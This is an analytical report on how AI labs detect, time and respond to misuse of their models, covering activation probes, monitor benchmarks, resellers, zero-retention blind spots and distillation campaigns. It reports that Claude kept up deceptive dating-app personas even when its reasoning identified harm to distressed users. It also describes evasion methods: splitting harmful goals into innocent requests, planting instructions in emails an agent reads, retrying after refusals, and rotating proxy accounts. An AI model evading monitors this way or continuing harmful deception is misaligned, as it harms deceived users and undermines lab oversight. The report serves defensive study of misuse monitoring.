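|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.02% | Almost nothing |
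| 24 hours | 97% | 50% | 0.8% |
| 14 days | 99.8% | 95% | 71% |

In a post for the London School of Economics, Schneider and Rizoiu wrote that removal after 24 hours could still reduce the number of further harmful posts by up to 50%. They added that a platform can react more slowly when either the half-life or the potential harm is greater. Greater potential harm allows more time because a platform that removes every harmful post also shortens the chains that follow, an effect left out of the formula above, which counts only what one post sets off directly.

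Suppose each post sets off 0.9 others on average, and each of those sets off 0.9 more, so that one post eventually leads to nine others. If the platform removes every post after one half-life, it halves each post's direct effect, to 0.45, but cuts the eventual total by 91%, to about 0.8. If it removes them after twelve half-lives, it cuts the total by only about 0.2%. Schneider and Rizoiu concluded that a 24-hour rule could reduce harm even on a service as fast as X. By this arithmetic, that holds only for posts so contagious that their chains would barely die out on their own.

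*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022) reports similar numbers from another simulation, in which a platform removed everything about a false story. Total posts fell by 93.8% if the removal came within 30 minutes, and by 55.6% if it came after four hours. The formula gives 93% and 57% for a half-life of five hours, so it is a reasonable approximation here. But the simulation assumed that the platform could find, check and remove all the material in time. The benefit dropped sharply when the platform acted on only a fraction of the stories.

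Truong and colleagues simulated the removal of illegal posts on a network of about 10,000 accounts taken from Twitter data. Removing posts within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw them, but removing them after more than a couple of weeks made almost no difference. The researchers had no data on whether illegal posts are more attractive than others, so they assumed both kinds are equally attractive. If people share pirated films more eagerly than ordinary posts, for example, delay matters more than it did in the simulation.

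### Speed and accuracy

Stein and colleagues argued that deciding quickly can wrong fewer people than waiting. In their example, Facebook could act today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, with a false-positive rate of 2%, or wait until tomorrow, when the attack affects 100,000, for a rate of 1%. Quick decisions may also wrong more people, because they often rest on less evidence.

- Acting today wrongs 2% of 1,000 users, or 20 people.
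- Acting tomorrow wrongs 1% of 100,000 users, or 1,000 people.

If an attack grows from 1,000 to 100,000 users while engineers halve a classifier's error rate per user, the better classifier still wrongs 50 times as many people. Growth this fast was plausible on Facebook, where chain letters had reached between 1% and 5% of all user communication within minutes. Engineers who spend an extra day on one classifier are also neglecting other attacks.

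Whether waiting reduces the number of people wronged depends on how fast the attack grows. If waiting a day halves the error rate but the attack doubles in that time, the number stays the same. If the attack grows more slowly, waiting wrongs fewer people. When an influence operation adds a few accounts a month, investigators have time to find the whole network before they act.

Stein and colleagues also counted mistakes only among the users the attack affected. A classifier that checks everyone makes mistakes in proportion to the number of legitimate users, which hardly changes from day to day. On a service with 100 million legitimate users, a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate wrongly flags 100,000 people, regardless of the attack's size. A day spent halving that rate would spare 50,000 of them.

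Legislators have tried to set the balance by law. Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and seven days for other illegal ones, which allowed more time for harder decisions. Critics attacked such laws as either too strict or not strict enough. Schneider and Rizoiu describe the EU's Digital Services Act as setting a 24-hour limit, but Truong and colleagues point out that it replaced exact deadlines with a duty to act "expeditiously".

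### One answer or weeks of use

The half-life formula can also apply to AI models, but its half-lives describe how posts spread. The equivalent on a chat service is the time in which half the harm from a user's access to the model occurs.

When one answer is enough to do the harm, this half-life is close to zero. Someone who gets working instructions for a weapon has them as soon as the model finishes writing, and the lab can't take them back by closing the account a minute later. The lab has to block the answer while the model is still generating it, as Anthropic can do, and accept the error rate of a decision made within seconds, mostly from a single conversation. A later investigation may still stop the user's next request or let the lab alert the police before anyone uses the instructions.

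Even an immediate refusal prevents harm only if the user needs the model, and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

Other operations, such as the "Date Bait" scam, need a model every day. If half of the harm from such a scam occurs in the first 14 days, a ban after one day can still prevent 95% of the harm, and a ban after a week can prevent 71%. If a scam instead does the same amount of harm every day for a planned 60 days, a ban at the end of day 7 prevents 53 days of harm, or 88% of the total.

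Those shares hold only if the operator doesn't come back. If the scammers open a new account three days after the ban and carry on as before, they lose three days out of 60, or 5%. A lab that cut its detection lag from seven days to one would gain very little against them unless it also slowed their return or recognised them sooner the next time.

Harm can also build up unevenly over time. The criminals whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters used a stolen API key for about three weeks. Cutting them off after one week would have reduced their time with the model by about two-thirds, but it might have prevented much less of the harm, because a single successful break-in can expose an organisation's data on the first day.

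## What can an AI lab see, and what is it missing?

AI labs check how people use their models at several points, starting when a request arrives and continuing through investigations that may come months later. The fast checks can stop an answer but are mostly based on a single conversation. The slow ones use far more evidence but often happen after the user already has what they wanted.

| Layer | What it examines | When it works |
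|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | The text of requests and answers | Before or during the answer |
| Probes | The model's internal activity | While the model is working |
| Account review | Many conversations from one account or organisation | Afterwards |
| Threat intelligence | Several accounts, together with evidence from outside the lab | During an investigation |

The model's own training comes before all of these. Meta trains its models to decline requests for help with hacking, then runs separate classifiers on the text going in and out, so that someone who gets past the training still faces another check. Some classifiers look for requests for malicious code or phishing messages, and others look for hostile instructions hidden in an email or web page that the model reads for a user.

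One of Anthropic's cases shows how the layers connect. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on how the chikungunya virus spreads and escapes the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange on the subject. Investigators found an unauthorised platform, undetectable from the blocked text alone, that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

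Account review matters most when each conversation looks harmless. A China-based studio used Claude to play people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas that had talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. The scale became clear only from the studio's traffic as a whole.

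### A probe that reads the model's activity

A text monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation. It can be precise, but running it at every step of a long task is slow and expensive. A probe is a much smaller program that works from activations, the numbers that the main model computes anyway as it processes text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe that the AI company Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe scores every token, which is a word or piece of a word.

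1. The probe takes the activations from selected layers of Beam and compresses them into a shorter list of numbers.
2. It uses that list to update a fixed-size memory of the conversation so far. Because the memory doesn't grow, a token late in a long task costs no more to score than an early one.
3. It converts the memory into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely harm is.
4. If the score passes a threshold, the system can steer Beam towards a safe answer. The score should fall if Beam refuses and rise again if it later starts to help.

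The team tested the probe on traces, which are complete records of an AI agent's work. They divided each trace into chunks, such as one request or one action, and used a language model to label each chunk harmful or safe. They set both the probe and a text monitor based on the model Kimi K3 to flag at most 5% of a set of benign traces. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, and the text monitor caught 72.7%. Running the probe reduced Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, although it required an extra graphics processor.

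Real traffic would probably be harder to classify. The labelling model left a chunk unlabelled when its answers to the policy questions led to conflicting verdicts, so the 93.1% excludes the most ambiguous material. The probe's training traces also came from the same process as the test, which presumably gave it an advantage over a general-purpose model. In another test, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks on Beam from the security testing company Gray Swan and estimated that the probe cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Because these attacks were recordings, the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

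A 5% false-positive rate would also be far too high for most of a lab's traffic. If 1,000 out of a million conversations were harmful, flagging 5% of the other 999,000 would produce 49,950 false positives. Even if the probe caught 931 of the harmful conversations, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The false-positive rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, because the benign traces in the calibration set were deliberately difficult. If the probe flagged only 0.1% of harmless conversations, about half of its flags would be correct. That might be enough to steer an answer or order a closer look, but not to close accounts automatically.

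### When does a conversation turn harmful?

A monitor that recognises a harmful conversation may still flag it at the wrong moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tested this with about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In others, someone plants an instruction in an email or other material the agent reads, and the agent obeys it. The user is then the victim, and a lab that closed the flagged account would punish the wrong person.

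For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and at message 25 commits to sending it. It then collects the passwords that come back and, at message 68, mails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would be too early, and one at message 71 would come after the theft.

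The table gives results for four kinds of monitor, all running on the same mid-sized model, Gemma 4. The middle columns show results when a monitor may flag at most 10% of benign transcripts. The last column gives the chance that a monitor scores a harmful transcript above a benign one, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

| What the monitor judges | Split-up goals: flagged at any point | Split-up goals: first flag inside the window | Planted instructions: harmful scored above benign |
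|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, by itself | 78.4% | 33.4% | 92.1% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | 52.1% |
| The agent's current action, in light of the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% | 98.5% |
| Passages that a separate step has extracted from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.0% |

Monitors that checked the agent's actions worked against both kinds of attack. The one that checked the conversation for bad intent did little better than guessing when the instruction came from a planted email. On split-up goals, even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window only half the time. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often at a preparatory step. An early flag wouldn't hurt an investigation, but automatic blocking is harder to justify when the agent hasn't yet done anything harmful.

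Refusals raised a similar problem. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts and changed the copies so that the agent refuses as soon as the harmful step arises. With most of the underlying models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. The benchmark counts these flags as errors because the agent did no harm. For account review, though, a refused request can be the most useful signal a lab gets. OpenAI's investigators learned about the campaign against Sanae Takaichi from a user who came back after ChatGPT had refused to help.

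The benchmark doesn't measure the labs' own systems, which may be better than these monitors. One model wrote every agent message and simulated every tool. Other models marked where harm began, and when two of them marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The timing scores are also somewhat too high, because the researchers picked each monitor's threshold using the same data they tested it on. Fixing the threshold in advance lowered Gemma's share of well-timed flags on split-up goals by about 12 percentage points on average.

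Real operators may also spread their work over many sessions, which a monitor that checks each conversation separately can't track. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but was less consistent when the requests came in smaller pieces.

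### The signals labs lack and the ones they gain

Most of the platforms' methods began with a signal from someone else, such as a spam report, a rejected friend request or a post that a journalist could read. Much of that evidence doesn't exist on a chat service.

| Signal | Social network | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from victims | Common, though attackers can fake them | Rare, because victims seldom know which model was involved |
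| Friends, followers and groups | Extensive | None in a one-to-one chat |
| Public posts that outsiders can inspect | Extensive | None until the user publishes something elsewhere |
| Audience reaction | Visible | Invisible |
| Payment, login and timing records | Available | Available, unless an intermediary hides the users |
| Plans, drafts and internal reports | Mostly hidden | Often visible |

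The loss of complaints is probably the most serious. The people who talked to the studio's invented personas had no reason to contact Anthropic, since the apps told them they were talking to humans. Some grew suspicious, but the studio's software tracked which ones, so the evidence of their doubts went to the people deceiving them. Complaints are incomplete on social networks too. Meta noted that users often took the AI-generated bait posts in the gift-card scheme for ordinary unwanted content, and so might never have reported them.

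Accounts at an AI lab have no friends or followers, so the lab also can't use anything like Deep Entity Classification, which judged an account by the accounts connected to it. Outsiders can't search other people's chats the way journalists and academics searched Twitter. They can find an operation only after it reaches a website, a social network or a radio station, which is too late for the lab to stop it early.

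But labs see material that operators never meant to publish. Investigators had to infer the Internet Research Agency's aims from its posts, payments and former employees. The Claude user who operated the fake-news program in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Another user, who ran about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood, kept a file of standing instructions that named senior United Arab Emirates officials as the intended readers of his work. Anthropic used such statements, along with other evidence, to link operations to their sponsors.

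Internal documents can also be misleading. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had a dashboard showing millions of views and likes for one official's account. The figures came from the company's own software, and Anthropic could not verify them.

A lab's model can also refuse a request before anything reaches the public. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for short insults aimed at the Chinese dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li". OpenAI's models declined to write personal attacks on him. But a refusal doesn't always stop the user. Claude refused to prepare a report for a Chinese police academy student, who tried again and obtained guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for "control".

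How much a ban achieves depends on how far the user's work has progressed. In June 2026, Anthropic banned a surveillance company that was still testing a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, and found no sign that the company had used the system's later stages on real targets. A consultant in Mali had already used Claude to design a system for monitoring the country's roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on its owners' computers with a different model, so the ban stopped his development work but not the surveillance.

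### Resellers and zero-retention contracts

A lab may not even keep the evidence in its own chats. Under a zero-retention contract, it doesn't store a customer's requests or the model's answers after the model responds. A hospital might want such a contract to protect its patients' privacy. Classifiers and probes can still act while the model handles a request, but account reviewers and investigators have nothing to read later.

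The platform that served the virus researchers hid their content by using a zero-retention service. According to Anthropic, the blocked grant application would normally have gone through that platform, which suggests that investigators saw it only because it took a different route. In May 2026, the month of the blocked request, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform. The operator regained access within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention terms.

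Resellers, which are proxy services that sell access to a model, make it hard to tell users apart, because one account can serve many customers. One account that looked like a single user relayed tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of those customers used it to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. An account reviewer would have found this mixed in with the other customers' work, and an average of the account's behaviour would not have matched any individual customer's. Resellers also carry much of the traffic for unauthorised distillation, in which another company trains its model on Claude's outputs.

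Anthropic concluded that it can offer advanced biology capabilities safely only if it can verify who its users are and keep some of their data. Keeping data reduces privacy for the many customers with nothing to hide, and a store of sensitive chats is a target for theft. In a partial compromise, cloud customers keep their own logs, and Anthropic's systems search them.

### What four cases reveal about lag

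A tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking man in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. Their researchers had reported that the Russian mercenary company Wagner founded the station in 2017. Most of the material read like the work of an ordinary local journalist. But the man also used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. These signs were already in the account, but it took outsiders who knew the station to explain what they meant.

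Anthropic's investigators found a network of about 70 fake news sites, which they traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operators used a single Claude account to write the stories, sometimes slanting the same article in opposite political directions for different readers. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. Most of the articles drew little response from real people.

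Anthropic wrote that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior" on 11 September 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. This could mean that investigators noticed the network that day, or that they later discovered what it had done that day. Anthropic places the disruption no earlier than December 2025, at least 11 weeks after the articles appeared. The delay was response lag if Anthropic noticed the network immediately, and at least partly detection lag if it didn't. Anthropic describes the ban as early because the network had not yet built a real audience, but the network had already published thousands of articles.

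The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks. That may be how long Anthropic took to detect them and cut them off, but the key's owner may have cancelled it, or the attackers may have switched to another. In one attack, the same group took only about three hours to get from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. The owner of a stolen key pays for the attacker's use and so might complain. That protection is weak when the theft is hard to distinguish from normal business, and a French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

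OpenAI announced the fourth case, an operation it named "Dark Clark", on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operation tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America through an invented research organisation, the Social Research Center. Russian operators apparently controlled the centre through a fake persona called Mia Clark. They recruited local people who seem to have believed the work was genuine, and these employees wrote much of what the centre published (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

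The centre's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, though they also used it to fake leaked documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A search for AI-written propaganda would therefore have missed most of the centre's output. OpenAI put the operation in category 5 of the Breakout Scale, higher than any other it had disrupted, so an operation can reach prominent people while the lab sees little more than its internal reports. The operators may have exaggerated in some of these reports, since they were telling a superior about their successes.

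The dates in these reports give only loose limits on how long the labs took. The table adds a fifth case, a small Russian team that used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, because Anthropic gave a starting date for it.

| Case | Dated activity | When the lab acted | What one can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Lengo Songo | None for the Claude account | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Nothing about the length of the lag, because the starting date is unknown |
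| Fake news sites | Near-identical articles on 11 September 2025 | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | At least 11 weeks from those articles to the ban |
| Stolen API key | About three weeks of use | Not stated | Three weeks in total, if Anthropic ended the use |
| "Dark Clark" | An action that the operators claimed for May 2026 | By 8 October 2026 | At most about five months from that action to the ban, but the start is unknown |
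| Drone software | Work began in mid-May 2026 | By the end of August 2026 | At most about 15 weeks in total |

None of the five gives separate figures for detection and response. The largest weakness of the evidence is that the labs choose which cases to publish and seldom give the lags or totals needed to judge them. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Published cases probably also over-represent careless operators, such as those who mention their employer in a chat, because such people are easier to catch and identify.

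One count in Anthropic's report comes closer to a survey. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search could cover only activity that Anthropic could tie to such institutions. Facebook, by contrast, reviewed 20,000 random accounts a day to estimate what all its systems had missed. A lab could draw a similar sample from the chats it keeps, but it would need a much larger one to find rare abuse. If one conversation in 100,000 belonged to an influence operation, a sample of 20,000 would have only about a one-in-five chance of including any such conversation.

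### Meta AI: both kinds of service in one company

Meta runs social networks as well as an AI assistant, Meta AI, so it can see both the preparation of an attack and its delivery. It analysed about a month of prompts that its classifier for cyber misuse had flagged. A prompt could fall into several categories.

| What the prompt asked for | Share of flagged prompts |
|---|---|
| Code to exploit a software flaw | Nearly 92% |
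| Software for controlling someone else's computer | About 15% |
| Code that makes a victim's computer connect back to the attacker | About 15% |
| Ransomware | 1.3% |
| Help with avoiding detection | 1% |

Requests for help deceiving people, for instance through phishing, also made up less than 5%. Meta found this surprising, because deception is usually the most common way into a victim's systems. It concluded that most of the users were still developing tools and had not begun using them.

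The classifier may explain part of the pattern, because a request for exploit code is easier to recognise than a phishing message, which can look like ordinary business correspondence. Meta cautioned that its observations depend on where and how it looks. It didn't publish the number of flagged prompts, their share of all prompts or how many were false positives. The percentages therefore describe the mix of prompts the classifier caught, and can't show whether cyber misuse of Meta AI is common or growing.

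Meta also looked at individual users who had tried persistently to get malicious material from the model. Many had little technical skill, and several couldn't carry out basic tasks on an Android phone. Meta inferred from this that AI is bringing in new attackers as well as helping experienced ones. Anthropic, by contrast, described AI agents breaking into several organisations at once. The two accounts are compatible, because Meta described a broad group of flagged users and Anthropic selected its most notable cases. Skilled attackers may also prefer models other than Meta's.

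One Meta AI user repeatedly asked for edits to a fake Meta security alert, to remove the emojis and add details about the victim's device and location. Others tried to create pages for stealing Facebook and Instagram passwords. Meta could learn whether an attack followed by comparing its assistant's drafts with the messages, links and suspicious logins on its own networks, while Anthropic would have to ask another company for that information.

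### Tips and shared indicators

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. The dating-app studio also used models from several companies. Claude played the invented personas, while other companies' models suggested replies for the real people on the apps and made the profile pictures.

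Companies therefore exchange indicators, which are identifying details such as web domains, account names and IP addresses. An indicator can partly replace a user report, because a lab that receives one learns that someone outside has seen abuse, and its investigators have something to search for. Meta shares indicators with other companies through its own system, ThreatExchange, and with governments as well through the Global Signal Exchange. To fight fraud, Meta exchanges information with more than 95 partners through these systems, and it says this has led to the removal of hundreds of thousands of accounts, scam links and other items.

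Labs take part in similar exchanges. OpenAI gave Anthropic a tip about a returning operator that led it to the Kenyan political posts, and gave Meta information that helped it find the invented Burke Institute. Anthropic shared evidence about the dating apps with Apple and Google, whose app stores distributed them, and with the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in its report, the Central African radio station and the Kenyan posts. Anthropic credits five of the others to its own investigations and two to internal detections. Outside sources contributed to as many as 37% of Facebook's network removals between 2018 and 2020, but nine selected cases are too few to show that AI labs depend less on outsiders than Facebook did.

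Tips also tend to be about abuse that leaves public traces. Journalists can notice a radio station or a website, but they are unlikely to see someone's missile software or a procurement plan. Anthropic credits none of its six weapons cases to an outside tip. An indicator from another company also doesn't prove that an account is abusive, since that company may be mistaken, or the indicator may be the address of a service that many innocent people share. The lab has to check the indicator against its own records, and under a zero-retention contract it can look for a match only in new traffic.

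## Do methods for linking fake accounts work on model APIs?

Tips help mostly with abuse that reaches the public. A large network of fraudulent accounts also leaves evidence in the lab's sign-up, payment and login records, so the platforms' methods for linking accounts should work best against these networks. Many of them belong to proxy services that resell access to a model.

### What a proxy service does

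Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so proxy services, also known as "transfer stations", sell access to it there. A service opens thousands of accounts under false identities, pays with fake or stolen cards, and often also uses API keys stolen from legitimate companies. Customers send their requests to the service, which spreads them over its accounts and returns the answers. Some services also save the conversations and sell them.

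Proxy services resemble the sellers of Twitter accounts that Thomas studied, except that they sell the use of their accounts rather than the accounts themselves. Both must register accounts in bulk from a limited stock of cards and connections, so the accounts tend to have traces in common. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the accounts attributed to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek shared payment methods, had identical usage patterns and were active at coordinated times. SynchroTrap looked for the same kind of coordination on Facebook. In the poxvirus case, Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to proxies that it shared with an "account farm", a bulk supplier of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

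Linked accounts can also send similar requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

Like spam rings, these networks survive the loss of individual accounts. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes operators whose traffic switched automatically to another route when a lab blocked the first.

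The agencies advised labs to watch for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists two more of the agencies' signals, which are accounts used from many IP addresses and accounts active around the clock. Paganini cautions that any one of these alone might mean nothing.

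### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic accuses Chinese AI companies of reaching Claude through proxy services and using its answers to train their own models. It published counts in February and September 2026, in which an exchange means one request and its answer.

| Company | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
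| Moonshot AI | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million | Not stated |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 on the peak day |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 during ten of the days |
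| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 accounts in all. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February exchange total. The two totals are a poor measure of growth because they cover different periods and some of the increase may come from better detection.

A limit on each account's volume could catch accounts like Alibaba's but would miss ones like Moonshot's, unless the lab first recognised that they belonged together. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests a day per account, which a programmer can easily exceed in a morning, although the accounts may have carried other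 traffic too.

Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which relied on disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

An earlier count suggests that the first discovery achieved little. In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. If both counts are right, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges, or about 80%, came after 5 June, when Anthropic already knew about the campaign or was about to discover it. Alternatively, Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after sending the letter. Anthropic also mentioned almost 25,000 accounts in the letter,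 which is hard to reconcile with the smaller pools in the September report.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A simultaneous switch by supposedly unrelated accounts could help link them, but it would be weak evidence by itself because many legitimate customers also try a new model on its first day.

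Stopping a campaign late may not prevent much of the harm. Anthropic's research found that distillation can substantially improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. After a ban, the company also keeps the answers it has already collected, whereas a spammer who loses an account can no longer send messages from it.

### Why Anthropic tries to identify the organisation

Anthropic says it tries to attribute the activity of proxy accounts to a specific organisation so that it can take more comprehensive action than banning the accounts one by one. Facebook removed whole influence networks at once for much the same reason, since operators can easily replace a single lost account.

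In the February cases, Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies that had seen the same actors. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led Anthropic to individual researchers at DeepSeek. For MiniMax, the timing of the traffic also matched the company's public product plans.

Attribution is harder when several organisations use the same proxy service. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator therefore has to find the accounts that one proxy service controls and also work out which customer sent each request. The platforms designed their methods for the first task. Shared cards, login addresses and registration patterns can identify the proxy service, but they can't show that one request came from Alibaba and the next from Xiaomi.

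The content of requests may not show whether accounts are linked either. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. One engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model and revealed internal code and working passwords. Such requests are as varied as any other customer's because real customers wrote them.

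A company can also obtain Claude's answers without running any accounts. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people who used Claude through other intermediaries. Account linking could expose an intermediary, but SenseTime would not appear in the lab's records of those conversations.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is a legitimate technique, and Anthropic acknowledges that AI labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to covert campaigns that copy another company's model without permission, usually through fraudulent accounts.

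AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that distillation is not illegal and is common outside China. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

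Later that month, China's commerce ministry said that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). After the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies on 8 September, the ministry called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, added that the agencies had provided no evidence. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

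The complaint about evidence deserves some weight, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It has published totals and described the kinds of evidence it used, but outsiders would need the underlying logs to check which company was responsible. Opening thousands of accounts under false names with stolen cards is fraud whatever the buyer does with the model's answers, so defending distillation as a technique doesn't excuse it. A lab can act against the fraud without identifying the buyer.

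The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

### Dating apps run through throwaway organisations

The dating-app studio that used Claude to play invented people also got its access through Chinese resellers. Its personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio mixed roughly three invented profiles with every real one, and paid the real people to make the video calls that Claude couldn't.

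Checks on individual conversations worked poorly in this case. Claude answered in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where a user had disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still continued the role-play.

The accounts were easier to spot. The studio used many throwaway organisations (customer accounts created for short-term use), as well as accounts that its employees held directly. Most were connected to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says that its general measures against account abuse often disrupt such accounts. Those measures can work without anyone understanding the fraud, because a card or an address that links an account to a known proxy service is enough, whatever the account is used for.

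But if a general system closes a throwaway account for reselling without looking at its content, the lab may never learn that the account belonged to a romance fraud, and the studio can carry on through another account. Anthropic needed an investigation to connect the accounts with the apps.

Anthropic's systems can require users to verify their identity when signals suggest reselling or use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. Facebook similarly used CAPTCHAs for suspicious clusters, which legitimate users could pass and carry on. An identity check asks more of users than a CAPTCHA because they have to hand over personal information. It also shows only who holds the account, so the lab still has to find out whose requests pass through it.

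In February, Anthropic also strengthened verification at registration for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most often.

### A detector that compares traffic with a baseline

Some detectors analyze the mix of requests instead of the accounts behind them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) presents one for model extraction, which means querying a model repeatedly to copy it or some of its abilities. The detector examines a "traffic window", a batch of 1,500 queries that may come from one account, several accounts or a whole service.

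1. A small language model converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The detector repeatedly compares pairs of batches from past traffic that the lab believes to be benign. This shows how much normal batches differ by chance.
3. It sets the alarm threshold so that 95% of those chance differences fall below it.
4. It compares each new window with 20 benign batches and raises an alarm if the average difference exceeds the threshold.

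The detector needs no examples of attacks. It measures the difference between two batches with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which in its squared form is:

difference = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the benign batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose normal queries have an average similarity of 0.50 to one another, while an attacker's queries average 0.70 to one another and 0.40 to normal ones. A window of normal queries gives 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0, while a window of only the attacker's queries gives 0.70 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.40.

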